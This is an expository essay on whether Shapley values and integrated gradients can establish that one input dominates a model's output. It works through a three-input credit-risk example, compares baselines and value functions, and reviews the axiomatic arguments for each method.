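# Whether feature attribution can establish that one input dominates a model's output

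## The question and the terms it needs

Feature attribution is a way of explaining the output of a predictive model, which takes in several pieces of information about a case and returns a number. An attribution method divides the difference between that number and a reference number into parts, one for each piece of information. Two prominent methods are Shapley values, which come from game theory, and integrated gradients, which use the model's derivatives. People tend to call the piece of information with the largest part the main reason for the result. Whether the parts support that reading depends a good deal on what "main reason" means, which ordinary usage doesn't specify.

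The question matters in practice. A bank that turns down an applicant because of a credit score needs to explain which items in the credit record account for the score. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, point out that naming a familiar bad sign, such as heavy use of credit cards, is not enough, because what that item contributed depends on how the model uses it and on whom the bank compares the applicant with. Courts face a similar problem when a defendant acted from several motives, some bad and some permissible. Strassfeld (1992), in *Causal Comparisons*, reports that they often ask which motive was "dominant" or "primary". An auditor may also suspect that a single variable, such as the applicant's college, drives most of a model's refusals.

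The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the student lender Earnest Operations alleges failures in how Earnest explained its refusals. It is the text of a $2.5 million settlement, which the Attorney General announced on July 10, 2025, according to a law firm's note, DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). The Attorney General alleged that Earnest used a model to generate the reasons for its refusals, and that the model sometimes produced no specific reason. An employee then had to work out why the model had declined the application without being able to see how it had reached that decision. Staff who declined applications by hand picked reasons from a drop-down menu that, at various times, lacked some of the educational variables that affected the scores. Earnest denied the allegations.

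An attribution method would have given that employee a number for every input, but they would still have needed a rule for deciding from those numbers which input was "the reason".

### Inputs, scores, baselines

An input, or feature, is one piece of information that a model receives, such as a recent missed payment. The score is the number that the model returns. The decision is the yes or no that results from comparing the score with a cut-off. Score and decision need separate names because they can behave differently. Suppose a high score means high risk and a lender refuses everyone at 40 or above. Applicants scoring 41 and 90 get the same refusal, while applicants scoring 39 and 41 get opposite decisions despite having nearly the same score. If an input adds two points to an applicant's score, removing those points would reverse the decision for the applicant at 41 but not for the one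 at 90.

An attribution is the number that a method assigns to one input as its contribution to one output. That number is always relative to a baseline, which is a reference case or set of cases. For example, "the missed payment added four points" means four points more than in a baseline case where the payment arrived on time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists a row of zeros, the population average, a sample from the training data, and a blurred copy of the image as common baselines. It calls an attribution additive when the inputs' numbers sum to the output minus the output at the baseline.

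The choice of baseline can determine whether one input appears to dominate. Sarpong and Commey show this with a very simple model that multiplies two inputs. Both inputs equal 1, so the output is 1. If the baseline sets both inputs to 0, Shapley values and integrated gradients each split the credit equally. If the baseline instead sets the first input to 1 and the second to 0, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the second input, although the model and its output have not changed.

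Something similar happens with more realistic credit records. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit (mostly credit cards). Compared with a broad sample of applicants who had only just passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. They then compared the applicant with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27 percent of their credit on average. This time, revolving credit use contributed most. The simulation doesn't show how often real lenders would see such a switch, but one case is enough to establish that "the main reason" is incomplete without a named comparison group.

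An attribution is also easily mistaken for evidence about the applicant or for a causal effect. Missed payments, credit inquiries and heavy card use all tend to reflect the same financial stress. Sudjianto and Burakov note that once a lender knows about the payments and the inquiries, card use may reveal little more about the chance of default, even where it accounts for a large share of the bad score. The input that contributes most to a score therefore need not be the strongest evidence that the applicant will default. A causal effect is the change that would follow if somebody altered the input. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. Reading them causally requires further assumptions about how the data came about, which people rarely state.

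### One case or the whole model

*Regional Explanations* (2026) distinguishes local explanations, which concern individual predictions, from global explanations, which concern a model's behavior across all the inputs it might receive.

US credit scores come with both global and local explanations. FICO (2026), the company behind the most widely used scores, publishes global weights of roughly 35 percent for payment history, 30 percent for amounts owed, 15 percent for length of credit history, and 10 percent each for new credit and the mix of credit types. *What's in my FICO® Scores?*, on the company's consumer site myFICO, adds that these weights describe the general population, and that nobody can measure the exact impact of a single factor on someone's score without looking at that person's entire report. Consumers also receive a few factors with their own score, listed in order, starting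 with the one that affected that score most. This list is a local explanation, and it can start with amounts owed even though payment history carries more weight overall.

Interactions between inputs can make an input's local and global importance differ even more. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a loan model in which income alone adequately explains the outcome for one applicant but has low relevance across the whole model, because other outcomes depend on combinations of features. A claim that one input dominated a particular output is local, so a chart of the model's generally important inputs can neither confirm nor refute it.

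### Why adding up is easy and interacting is not

In a traditional credit scorecard, each characteristic earns a certain number of points, and the points add up to the score. Sudjianto and Burakov note that someone using 85 percent of their credit limit gets the same points for it whether they have a spotless fifteen-year record or a two-year record with accounts recently past due. This is a rather crude description of risk, but it makes explanation simple, because a characteristic's contribution is its points minus the baseline's points and doesn't depend on anything else in the file.

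Many newer credit models use gradient-boosted trees, which add together the outputs of a long series of decision trees. In these models, the effect of card use can vary with other inputs, such as payment history and the age of the file. This is an interaction, meaning that the combined effect of several inputs is not the sum of their separate effects. Interactions were a problem long before machine learning. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of a 1974 paper on human genetics, uses the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar while his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick in the wall tells us nothing about who built more of it, since neither man would have built any wall without the other.

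Lewontin concluded that where causes interact, it is conceptually impossible to assign amounts to the causes of an individual event. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) disagree. In *Degrees of Token Causality*, they review a large body of psychological research and argue that people do think about particular causes in degrees, and that the degrees are useful, for instance in picking out which causes deserve attention. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks talk of degrees is useless, but evidence that people grade causes does not show that each man has one correct share of a wall when one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks.

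### An applicant with three inputs

A small invented model makes the difficulty concrete. It scores credit risk, and a higher score is worse (the reverse of FICO's scale). It has three inputs:

- A, a short credit history
- B, a recent missed payment
- C, card balances near their limit

Each is 1 if present and 0 if not, and the formula is

score = 12A + 4B + 2C + 24BC

The last term is the interaction. It adds 24 points only when B and C are both present, on the idea that a missed payment looks far more worrying in someone whose cards are nearly full. The applicant has all three problems and scores 12 + 4 + 2 + 24 = 42. For the baseline, take an applicant with none of them, who scores 0, which leaves all 42 points to explain. There are eight possible combinations:

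| Inputs present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 12 |
| B | 4 |
| C | 2 |
| A and B | 16 |
| A and C | 14 |
| B and C | 30 |
| A, B and C | 42 |

Without the interaction term, the model is an ordinary scorecard. The applicant scores 18, and 12 of those points come from the short history. The short history changes the score by 12 points whether we add it to a clean file or remove it from the full one, so it is the only sensible answer to which input contributed most.

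With the term restored, which input ranks first depends on how we measure. If we start from the clean file and add one input by itself, A adds 12 points, B adds 4 and C adds 2, so A, the short history, ranks first. If we instead start from the actual applicant and remove one input while keeping the other two, the score falls by 12 without A, 28 without B and 26 without C. B, the missed payment, then ranks first and A ranks last.

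Neither set of changes sums to 42. The changes from adding inputs singly sum to 18, because the 24 joint points never appear. The changes from removing them singly sum to 66, because removing either B or C eliminates the joint points, so they are counted twice. An additive method has to count them exactly once, so it needs a rule for dividing them between B and C. Shapley values divide them by averaging each input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. The model's formula adds the 24 points when B and C are both present, but it contains no rule for dividing them.

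### Four things "dominates" could mean

Strassfeld, writing about how courts divide responsibility for an injury, considered the sentence "A was a more important cause of C than was B". Some lawyers hold that such sentences are nonsense where both causes were necessary, since neither could then have been more necessary than the other. Strassfeld disagreed. On that account the trouble is an excess of meanings, which are inconsistent with one another, and the article goes on to examine five of them. For a model's output, at least four everyday meanings are in play when someone says that an input dominates:

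- It contributed more than any other input.
- It contributed more than half of the total.
- It was necessary: without it, the decision would have been different.
- It was sufficient: it would have produced the decision without help from the others.

An input can contribute more than any other and still contribute much less than half. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examined a credit-risk model with seventeen features. Averaged over a hundred cases, the top five features together carried 67.4 percent of the attribution, and it took eight to reach 80 percent. In the running example, the score is 42, so an input must contribute more than 21 to account for most of it. No input reaches 21 when we add it alone. When we remove inputs from the full file, B and C both exceed 21, and we would have to say that each of them accounts for most of the same score.

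Necessity and sufficiency concern the decision, so they need a cut-off. In this example, the lender refuses anyone who scores 20 or more. The applicant would have scored 14 without the missed payment and 16 without the high balances, so the lender would have approved the loan in either case. Without the short history, the score would still have been 30. So B and C were each necessary for the refusal, and A was not. None of the three was sufficient, because the highest score any of them produces alone is 12.

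If we lower the cut-off to 10, the short history alone is sufficient for a refusal, and neither of the other two inputs is. But no input is necessary any more, because the applicant still scores at least 14 whichever one we take away. With the higher cut-off, the same file and formula gave two necessary inputs and no sufficient one.

Researchers who build explanation tools also separate these questions. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) distinguish counterfactual explanations, which consist of the smallest changes that would flip a prediction, from abductive explanations, which consist of a minimal set of facts that guarantees the prediction. They treat attribution, which concerns how much each feature contributed, as a separate family of methods with its own mathematics.

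Some of the same trouble arises in the plain scorecard, which has no interaction term. The applicant scored 18, and the short history supplied two thirds of that, so it was both the largest contribution and more than half the total. But if the lender refuses everyone who scores 5 or above, it would still refuse this applicant without the short history, because the score would be 6.

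## How Shapley values divide an output among inputs

In the running example, 24 of the applicant's 42 points appear only when the missed payment and the high card balances occur together. People who earn more together than they would apart face a similar problem when they divide the proceeds, which game theorists have long studied. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley used three axioms to derive a measure of what taking part in a game is worth to a player. He assumed that the players cooperate, that they can transfer their winnings, and that a list of what each group can obtain represents the game adequately. The rules of a game determine that list, but someone has to construct it for a predictive model, and most of the disagreement about Shapley values in machine learning is about how to do that.

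### The average over all orderings

A coalition is a set of players, and the value function v gives the amount v(S) that each coalition S can obtain by itself. In the credit example, the players are the inputs A (short history), B (missed payment) and C (high balances). A coalition is a set of inputs held at the applicant's actual values while the others are absent. For now, "absent" means set to 0, as in the clean file, so the table of eight scores gives v for every coalition.

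The change in value when an input joins a coalition is its marginal contribution. For C this is 2 points if B is still absent and 26 if B is already there. Shapley's solution amounts to letting the inputs join one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's expected marginal worth "to a coalition formed at random". Three inputs can join in six orders:

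| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 4 | 26 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 28 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 4 | 26 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 4 | 26 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 28 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 28 | 2 |
| Average | 12 | 16 | 14 |

So the missed payment gets 16 points, the high balances 14 and the short history 12, which sum to 42. As a formula, the attribution φ of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

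The sum runs over all coalitions S that don't contain i, n is the number of inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S join before i. For B, that share is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for {A}, 1/6 for {C} and 1/3 for {A, C}. B's marginal contributions to these coalitions are 4, 4, 28 and 28, respectively, so the weighted sum is again 16.

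### The axioms

There are many other ways to divide 42 points. The case for this one rests on four axioms, to which Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, gives their usual names:

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to the value of the full coalition, minus the value of the empty one if that isn't zero.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same attribution.
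- Null player: an input that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each input's attribution is the sum of its attributions in those two.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives Shapley's original list of three axioms, one of which covers both efficiency and the null player.

In the running example, these axioms allow only one answer. Additivity lets us treat 12A, 4B, 2C and 24BC as four separate models. In 12A, the other inputs are null players, so A gets all 12 points. For the same reason, B gets 4 from 4B and C gets 2 from 2C. In 24BC, A is a null player and B and C are interchangeable, so B and C get 12 each. The totals are 12 for A, 16 for B and 14 for C.

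The symmetry axiom forces us to average over all the orderings equally. Without it, we could use only one order, or weight some orders more than others, and still satisfy the other three axioms, as Heskes, Claassen and colleagues explain in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020). Using only the order A, B, C would give the high balances 26 points and the missed payment 4.

According to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, Shapley proved uniqueness for superadditive games, in which two separate groups never obtain less together than they would apart. A credit model can easily break that condition, for instance if two warning signs overlap and together add less than the sum of their separate effects. Neyman's uniqueness result covers any game and requires the axioms to hold only for that game's subgames and their sums and differences.

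### From games to predictions

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trace how Shapley values came to be used to explain individual predictions. In 2009, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Šikonja retrained a model on every possible subset of the inputs, so that an absent input was one the model had never seen. In 2014, Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead kept a single trained model and averaged its output over the absent inputs, which they assumed were independent and uniformly distributed. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in 2017. Heskes and colleagues credit that paper with the recent surge of interest, because it offered efficient ways to compute the values and brought several rival explanation methods into the same framework.

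Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with a uniqueness theorem that they thought didn't need the symmetry axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample, a model that multiplies three inputs. Introducing the inputs in one fixed order gives all the credit to the last one and still meets Lundberg and Lee's three remaining conditions.

Restoring symmetry easily fixes that error, but Sundararajan and Najmi's main complaint is harder to address. A trained model normally needs a value for every input, so v(S) is undefined until someone chooses replacements for the inputs outside S. Researchers have chosen them in several ways, with very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless" in the paper's words.

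### What to put in place of an absent input

The simplest rule is to copy the absent inputs from a single baseline case. The running example has used an applicant with a clean file as the baseline. Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with someone who has a missed payment, a long history and low balances. That person scores 4, which leaves 38 points to explain. The attributions become 12 for the short history, 0 for the missed payment and 26 for the high balances.

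The missed payment gets nothing because the two people don't differ in that respect. The high balances get 26 because B is now present in every coalition, including the empty one, so adding C always adds the 24 joint points. C has replaced B as the top input and now accounts for more than two thirds of the total, whereas no input reached half before.

Both comparisons are valid. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing the baseline to suit the explanation's user. Someone who has been refused a loan may want to know only about things they can change, and a baseline that matches them on everything else limits the attributions to those things. If the applicant cannot change a short history, the baseline should have the same short history, and the attributions are then 0, 16 and 14.

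If no single case is an obvious baseline, one can use a reference group instead. The interventional (or marginal) value function holds the present inputs at the applicant's values, fills in the absent ones from a randomly drawn member of the group without regard to the present ones, and averages the resulting scores. Each input's Shapley value is then the average of its single-baseline values across the group. If half the group has a clean file and the other half has only a missed payment, the applicant's attributions are 12, 8 and 20. These sum to 40, the difference between the applicant's score of 42 and the group's average of 2.

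The conditional (or observational) value function accounts for dependence between inputs by drawing the absent inputs only from cases that match the applicant on the inputs in the coalition. If the coalition contains only the high balances, the function averages the score over people with high balances, who may be more likely than others to have missed a payment. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, and that the choice of value function is often the most consequential one in a Shapley analysis.

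### An input that the model ignores

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference between the interventional and conditional functions with a model that has two inputs, x1 and x2, and outputs x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. When both inputs equal 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide between them.

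With the interventional function, knowing x1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Knowing only x2 leaves it at 0.5, because x1 still varies at random. So x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0.

With the conditional function, knowing x2 also reveals x1, because the two always match. Whichever input joins first raises the expected output to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each input therefore gets 0.25, although the model never uses x2.

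This doesn't violate the null player axiom, because the axiom concerns the value function, and in the conditional value function x2 adds something to the empty coalition. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish two kinds of irrelevance. An input is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the output, and statistically irrelevant if it carries no information about the outcome. The copy is functionally but not statistically irrelevant.

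Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same thing in real data on 442 diabetes patients. They fitted a linear model to ten inputs, and it used only three. Conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven. They also found a practical problem with estimating conditional values directly from the training data. If none of an applicant's exact values occurs in anyone else's record, matching on any single input leaves only the applicant's own record. The first input added therefore gets all the credit in every ordering, and all the inputs get equal attributions, whatever the model does. Smoothing the data helps, but the attributions depend on how much is applied, and it isn't clear how much is right.

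### The causal argument for interventional values

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional function is the right one in principle. They rely on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. Seeing that someone has high balances tells us something about their payment record, but typing a higher balance into a form doesn't change that record.

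They then distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The characteristics may influence each other, but anyone with access to the model can change one number and leave the rest alone. The numbers cause the output but not each other. To find the effect of setting some of them, we should therefore average the output while the others vary as they normally do, without conditioning on the ones we set. This average is the interventional value, and computing it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the applicant's life.

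Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values, but to make the calculation feasible they assumed that the inputs were independent, which gave interventional values. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with interventional values from the start, and they wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve the software by estimating conditional values more accurately.

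They also ran experiments on linear models, taking an input's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. Interventional estimates came closer to this than conditional ones did. It is hard to see this as independent support, because for linear models that formula is itself the interventional Shapley value, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* The conditional values were therefore bound to differ from it whenever the inputs were correlated.

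The main objection to interventional values is that they depend on how the model treats cases that never occur. Chen and colleagues attribute this objection to Frye and colleagues, who complained of "impossible data points". In the example with the copy, the interventional calculation uses the model's output for x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, a combination that never occurs in the data.

If two inputs, x1 and x2, always match, then a model that outputs x1, a model that outputs x2, and a model that outputs their average give identical outputs in every case that can arise. Interventional values credit x1 alone in the first model, x2 alone in the second, and both equally in the third, while conditional values split the credit equally in all three. Interventional values are the useful ones for an auditor who wants to know whether the code uses a forbidden field. But if a flexible model learned from data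 in which the inputs always matched, its interventional values partly depend on how it behaves when they differ, which the data did not determine.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They then ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was to be expected because logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so the interventional ranking puts first the inputs whose replacement changes the prediction most.

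The conditional ranking did better when the researchers took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The aim was to find those 40 genes, whether or not the model used them, and conditional values recovered more of them than interventional values did. The fitted model tended to use only one gene from a correlated group, and conditional values spread the credit over the whole group. When the researchers switched to a type of model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, interventional values improved too.

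Giving credit to inputs the model doesn't use can be helpful. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may still depend on a sensitive characteristic through correlated inputs after developers remove the characteristic itself. Conditional Shapley values can reveal this dependence, but so can simpler checks of the correlations.

### Causal relations among the inputs

Heskes and colleagues object to interventional values for a different reason. If one input influences another in the real world, changing the first would also change the output through the second, and interventional values leave out this indirect effect. Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. A winter day and an autumn day at 13 degrees get the same explanation, though that is warm for winter and cool for autumn. People looking for an explanation would probably want it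 to mention the season.

Their causal Shapley values also set the present inputs, but they let the absent inputs respond as they would in the world, so the credit depends on the direction of causation. Suppose that x2 in the earlier example records a job loss and x1 a missed payment, and that the two always occur together. The model still uses only x1. If job losses cause missed payments, setting x2 to 1 also makes x1 equal to 1, and the credit is split. If missed payments cause job losses, setting x2 has no effect on x1, and x2 gets no credit.

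An asymmetric variant, which Frye and colleagues proposed, considers only orderings in which causes join before their effects. Combined with causal values, it gives the job loss all the credit. The 0.5 to be divided can therefore end up in very different places:

| Rule for absent inputs | x1 (used by the model) | x2 (matches x1) |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
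| Causal, x1 causes x2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, x2 causes x1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal, x2 causes x1 and always joins first | 0 | 0.5 |

A drawback of the asymmetric variant is that declaring a causal order can change how credit is divided even when the data and the model stay the same. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. When the inputs are independent, they share the credit equally. If we declare that the first input comes before the second, with a causal influence of zero strength, all the credit goes to the second.

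Conditional values can also mislead anyone who wants to learn about the world from a model. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The patient's glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. We would expect a reading of 125 from a diabetic who ate nothing or from a healthy person who ate 100 grams. Once we know the reading, a big breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely, and Shapley values give it a negative attribution.

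That is reasonable for a predictor but would be absurd as a claim about health. Martin and Haufe's modified values set the other inputs by intervention instead of conditioning on them, and the breakfast's attribution disappears. This requires knowing that both diabetes and breakfast affect glucose, which the data alone can't generally establish.

All the causal variants share that requirement. One of the best known is do-Shapley, which Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) trace to Jung and colleagues in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*. Here v(S) is the expected outcome if somebody set the inputs in S to their actual values, given a diagram of which variables affect which. In a salary example, age affects education and education affects seniority. Interventional values ignore the effect of education on seniority, while conditional values treat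 education as if it could affect age. Do-Shapley avoids both problems if the diagram is right and the data are sufficient to work out every effect. Jung and colleagues' method needed a separate formula for each coalition, and Parafita and colleagues replaced those formulas with one trained model of the whole causal system.

Even when the causal structure is known, researchers disagree about which Shapley values to use. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, propose a counterfactual version and prove that it meets three requirements, including that more abnormal causes get more credit. They found no earlier method that meets all three. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, assign credit to the arrows of the causal diagram instead of the inputs, and show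 that only their method meets a different set of four requirements. They object to the asymmetric variant because it always adds a cause before its effects, so the cause never gets credit for interacting with them. Each method does best on the requirements its developers chose, and those requirements are open to dispute.

### The cost of exact calculation

With p inputs there are 2^p coalitions, and an exact calculation may need the value of every one. Three inputs make 8 coalitions, 17 make 131,072, and 30 make more than a billion. Interventional values require averaging the model's output over a reference group for each coalition, so with 17 inputs and a group of 100 people, explaining one applicant could take about 13 million model runs. Conditional values are even harder to calculate because the analyst must also estimate how the absent inputs are distributed given each set of present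 ones.

Some models allow shortcuts, such as the formula for linear models. For most others, analysts sample orderings or coalitions. One method draws random orderings and averages each input's marginal contributions over them, storing coalition values for reuse. Janzing and colleagues describe another, KernelSHAP, which samples coalitions and fits an additive formula to their values, with weights chosen so that fitting all the coalitions would give the exact Shapley values. Both methods produce estimates, so inputs with similar attributions can swap ranks between runs.

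### What the uniqueness theorem guarantees

Once we accept the four axioms and fix a value function, there is exactly one way to divide the output. But the theorem doesn't determine which value function to use. Sundararajan and Najmi partly addressed this by stating the axioms for the model itself and adding two conditions: an input's units must not affect its attribution, and if the output never falls as an input rises, raising that input must not lower its attribution. Single-baseline Shapley values are the only method that satisfies all these conditions, though the user still has to choose the baseline.

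The axioms also don't define a main cause. They fix each input's share, so calling the largest share "the main reason" needs its own justification. With a clean file as the baseline, the missed payment has the largest attribution, but its 16 points are only 38 percent of the total. Its attribution is 2 points higher than that of the high balances because it adds 4 points by itself and they add 2, although both were necessary for the refusal at the 20-point cut-off.

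## How integrated gradients divide an output among inputs

Integrated gradients move all the inputs together from their baseline values to their actual values in small steps, and add up how much each input contributes to the output along the way. Shapley values instead switch each input in a single step. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients for neural networks, where one image can have thousands of pixels as inputs.

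### Slopes, and where they vanish

The gradient of a model at a given point is a list of slopes, one per input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model the slopes are the coefficients, so an input's slope times its distance from the baseline is exactly its contribution. In other models, the same calculation using the slopes at the actual case may not give each input's contribution.

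This fails when a model saturates, meaning its output stops changing once an input passes some level. Sundararajan and colleagues use a model whose output equals its single input x up to 1 and then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the actual value is 2, x raises the output from 0 to 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so x would get no credit. Real networks saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes feeding an image classifier a series of images running from a baseline to a photograph. The output for the correct label climbed early in the series and then hardly moved.

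Integrated gradients therefore use the slopes along the whole line from the baseline x′ to the actual case x:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope for input i, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual case. An input's attribution is its average slope along the line multiplied by its change from the baseline to the actual case. In the saturating model, the slope is 1 for half the line and 0 for the rest, so x's attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full change in the output.

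The attributions sum to the output minus the output at the baseline if the model is continuous and has slopes almost everywhere. Over each tiny step, the change in the output is found by multiplying each input's slope by that input's change and adding the results. Adding up these changes over all the steps gives the total difference. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, which corresponds to the efficiency property of Shapley values.

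### The running example again

To apply the formula to the credit model, we have to let A, B and C take any value between 0 and 1. On the line from the clean file to the applicant, all three equal t. The slope for A is always 12. The slope for B is 4 + 24C and the slope for C is 2 + 24B. Because C and B equal t, these slopes are 4 + 24t and 2 + 24t. Since t averages one half, the attributions for A, B and C are 12, 16 and 14, the same as the Shapley values.

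Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the two methods coincide exactly when the model is the sum of a multilinear part and an additive part. The multilinear part may multiply different inputs together but never an input by itself. The additive part is a sum of functions that each depend on a single input. The two methods agree on the credit formula because it meets this condition, but many models don't.

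### Where the two methods part

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the same output differently. They do so for f = b²c when both inputs go from 0 to 1. On the straight line between those points, b and c both equal t. The slope for b is 2bc, or 2t², which averages two thirds. The slope for c is b², or t², which averages one third. Each input changes by 1, so these averages are the integrated gradients attributions. Shapley values give each input one half, because neither produces any output alone. Whichever input is added last gets the whole output, and each is last in half the orderings.

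| Measure | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fall in output when removed | 1 | 1 |

Depending on the row, b accounts for most of the output, for half of it, or for all of it.

Shapley values with a single baseline use only the outputs at the corners, where every input has either its baseline or its actual value. Because b² equals b at 0 and 1, b²c and bc have the same outputs at the corners and therefore the same Shapley values. Integrated gradients use the outputs in between, where the two models differ. Halfway along the line, bc is 0.25 and b²c is 0.125. A 1 percent rise in b there raises b²c by about 2 percent, while the same rise in c raises it by 1 percent.

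Integrated gradients divide a product of powers among the inputs in proportion to their exponents, if we measure the inputs from the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of one input raised to the hundredth power and multiplied by another. Integrated gradients give the first input 100/101 of the credit, while Shapley values give it half, a split Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider naive. Their criticism is reasonable if we want to know which input the output responds to more strongly as both increase from the baseline. But removing either input would make the output zero, so 100/101 is a poor guide to which input was necessary.

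Integrated gradients and Shapley values are still closely related. Sundararajan and Najmi show that, for a smooth model, you can cut every input into small pieces and compute Shapley values with each piece as a player. Each input's total then approaches its integrated gradients value as the pieces shrink. For b²c, cutting both inputs in half already raises b's share from 1/2 to 7/12.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree more starkly when the model returns the smaller of two inputs. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the smaller input because it is the only one with a slope above zero anywhere on the line, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues think it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. Integrated gradients could mislead someone judging dominance here, because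 the larger input has an attribution of zero even though setting it to its baseline would reduce the output to zero.

It isn't clear how often such differences matter in practice. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on simulated tabular data and compared the two methods on a hundred random cases. They judged the differences "not excessively big", but described their simulations as limited.

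### Why a straight line

Integrated gradients use mathematics that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 as a value for games with a continuum of players. Economists later used it to share joint costs. In that setting, the inputs are the participants' demands, the baseline is zero demand, and the output is the total cost. If the cost depends only on total demand, each participant pays in proportion to their own demand. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with a cost equal to the cube of the total. Demands of 5 and 1 cost 216, which integrated gradients divide into 180 and 36, the same five-to-one ratio as the demands. Shapley values divide it into 170 and 46.

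Other routes from the baseline to the actual case also give complete attributions. For b²c, raising b first and then c gives all the credit to c, and raising c first gives it all to b. Shapley values average over such routes, which change one input at a time. The choice of a straight line therefore needs a justification, and Sundararajan and colleagues offered one based on axioms.

They began with four requirements: completeness, zero credit for inputs the model ignores, attributions that add up when models do, and identical attributions for networks that compute the same function. They claimed that only path methods, which add up slopes along some route, always meet all four. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that this claim is false as stated. It relies on a theorem from cost sharing, where higher demand never lowers the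 cost and nobody pays a negative share. A model's output can fall as an input rises, so attributions can legitimately be negative, and routes that double back on themselves then also meet the requirements. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by also requiring that no attribution be negative when moving inputs toward their actual values never lowers the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the straight line is the only single route that gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles when they have the same baseline and the same actual value. Lerma and Lucas found others. The requirement covers only those cases, so a route can be straight in them and bend in the rest. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn ruled out these other routes by also requiring that the choice of an input's units and zero point not affect the credit. They also proved that several other sets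 of axioms single out integrated gradients, but thought it unlikely that one attribution method is best for every purpose.

### Computing the integral

In practice, a program computes the slopes at evenly spaced points on the line and averages them. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5 percent of the exact value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. By comparison, computing Shapley values for an image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 runs of the model for a single ordering of the pixels.

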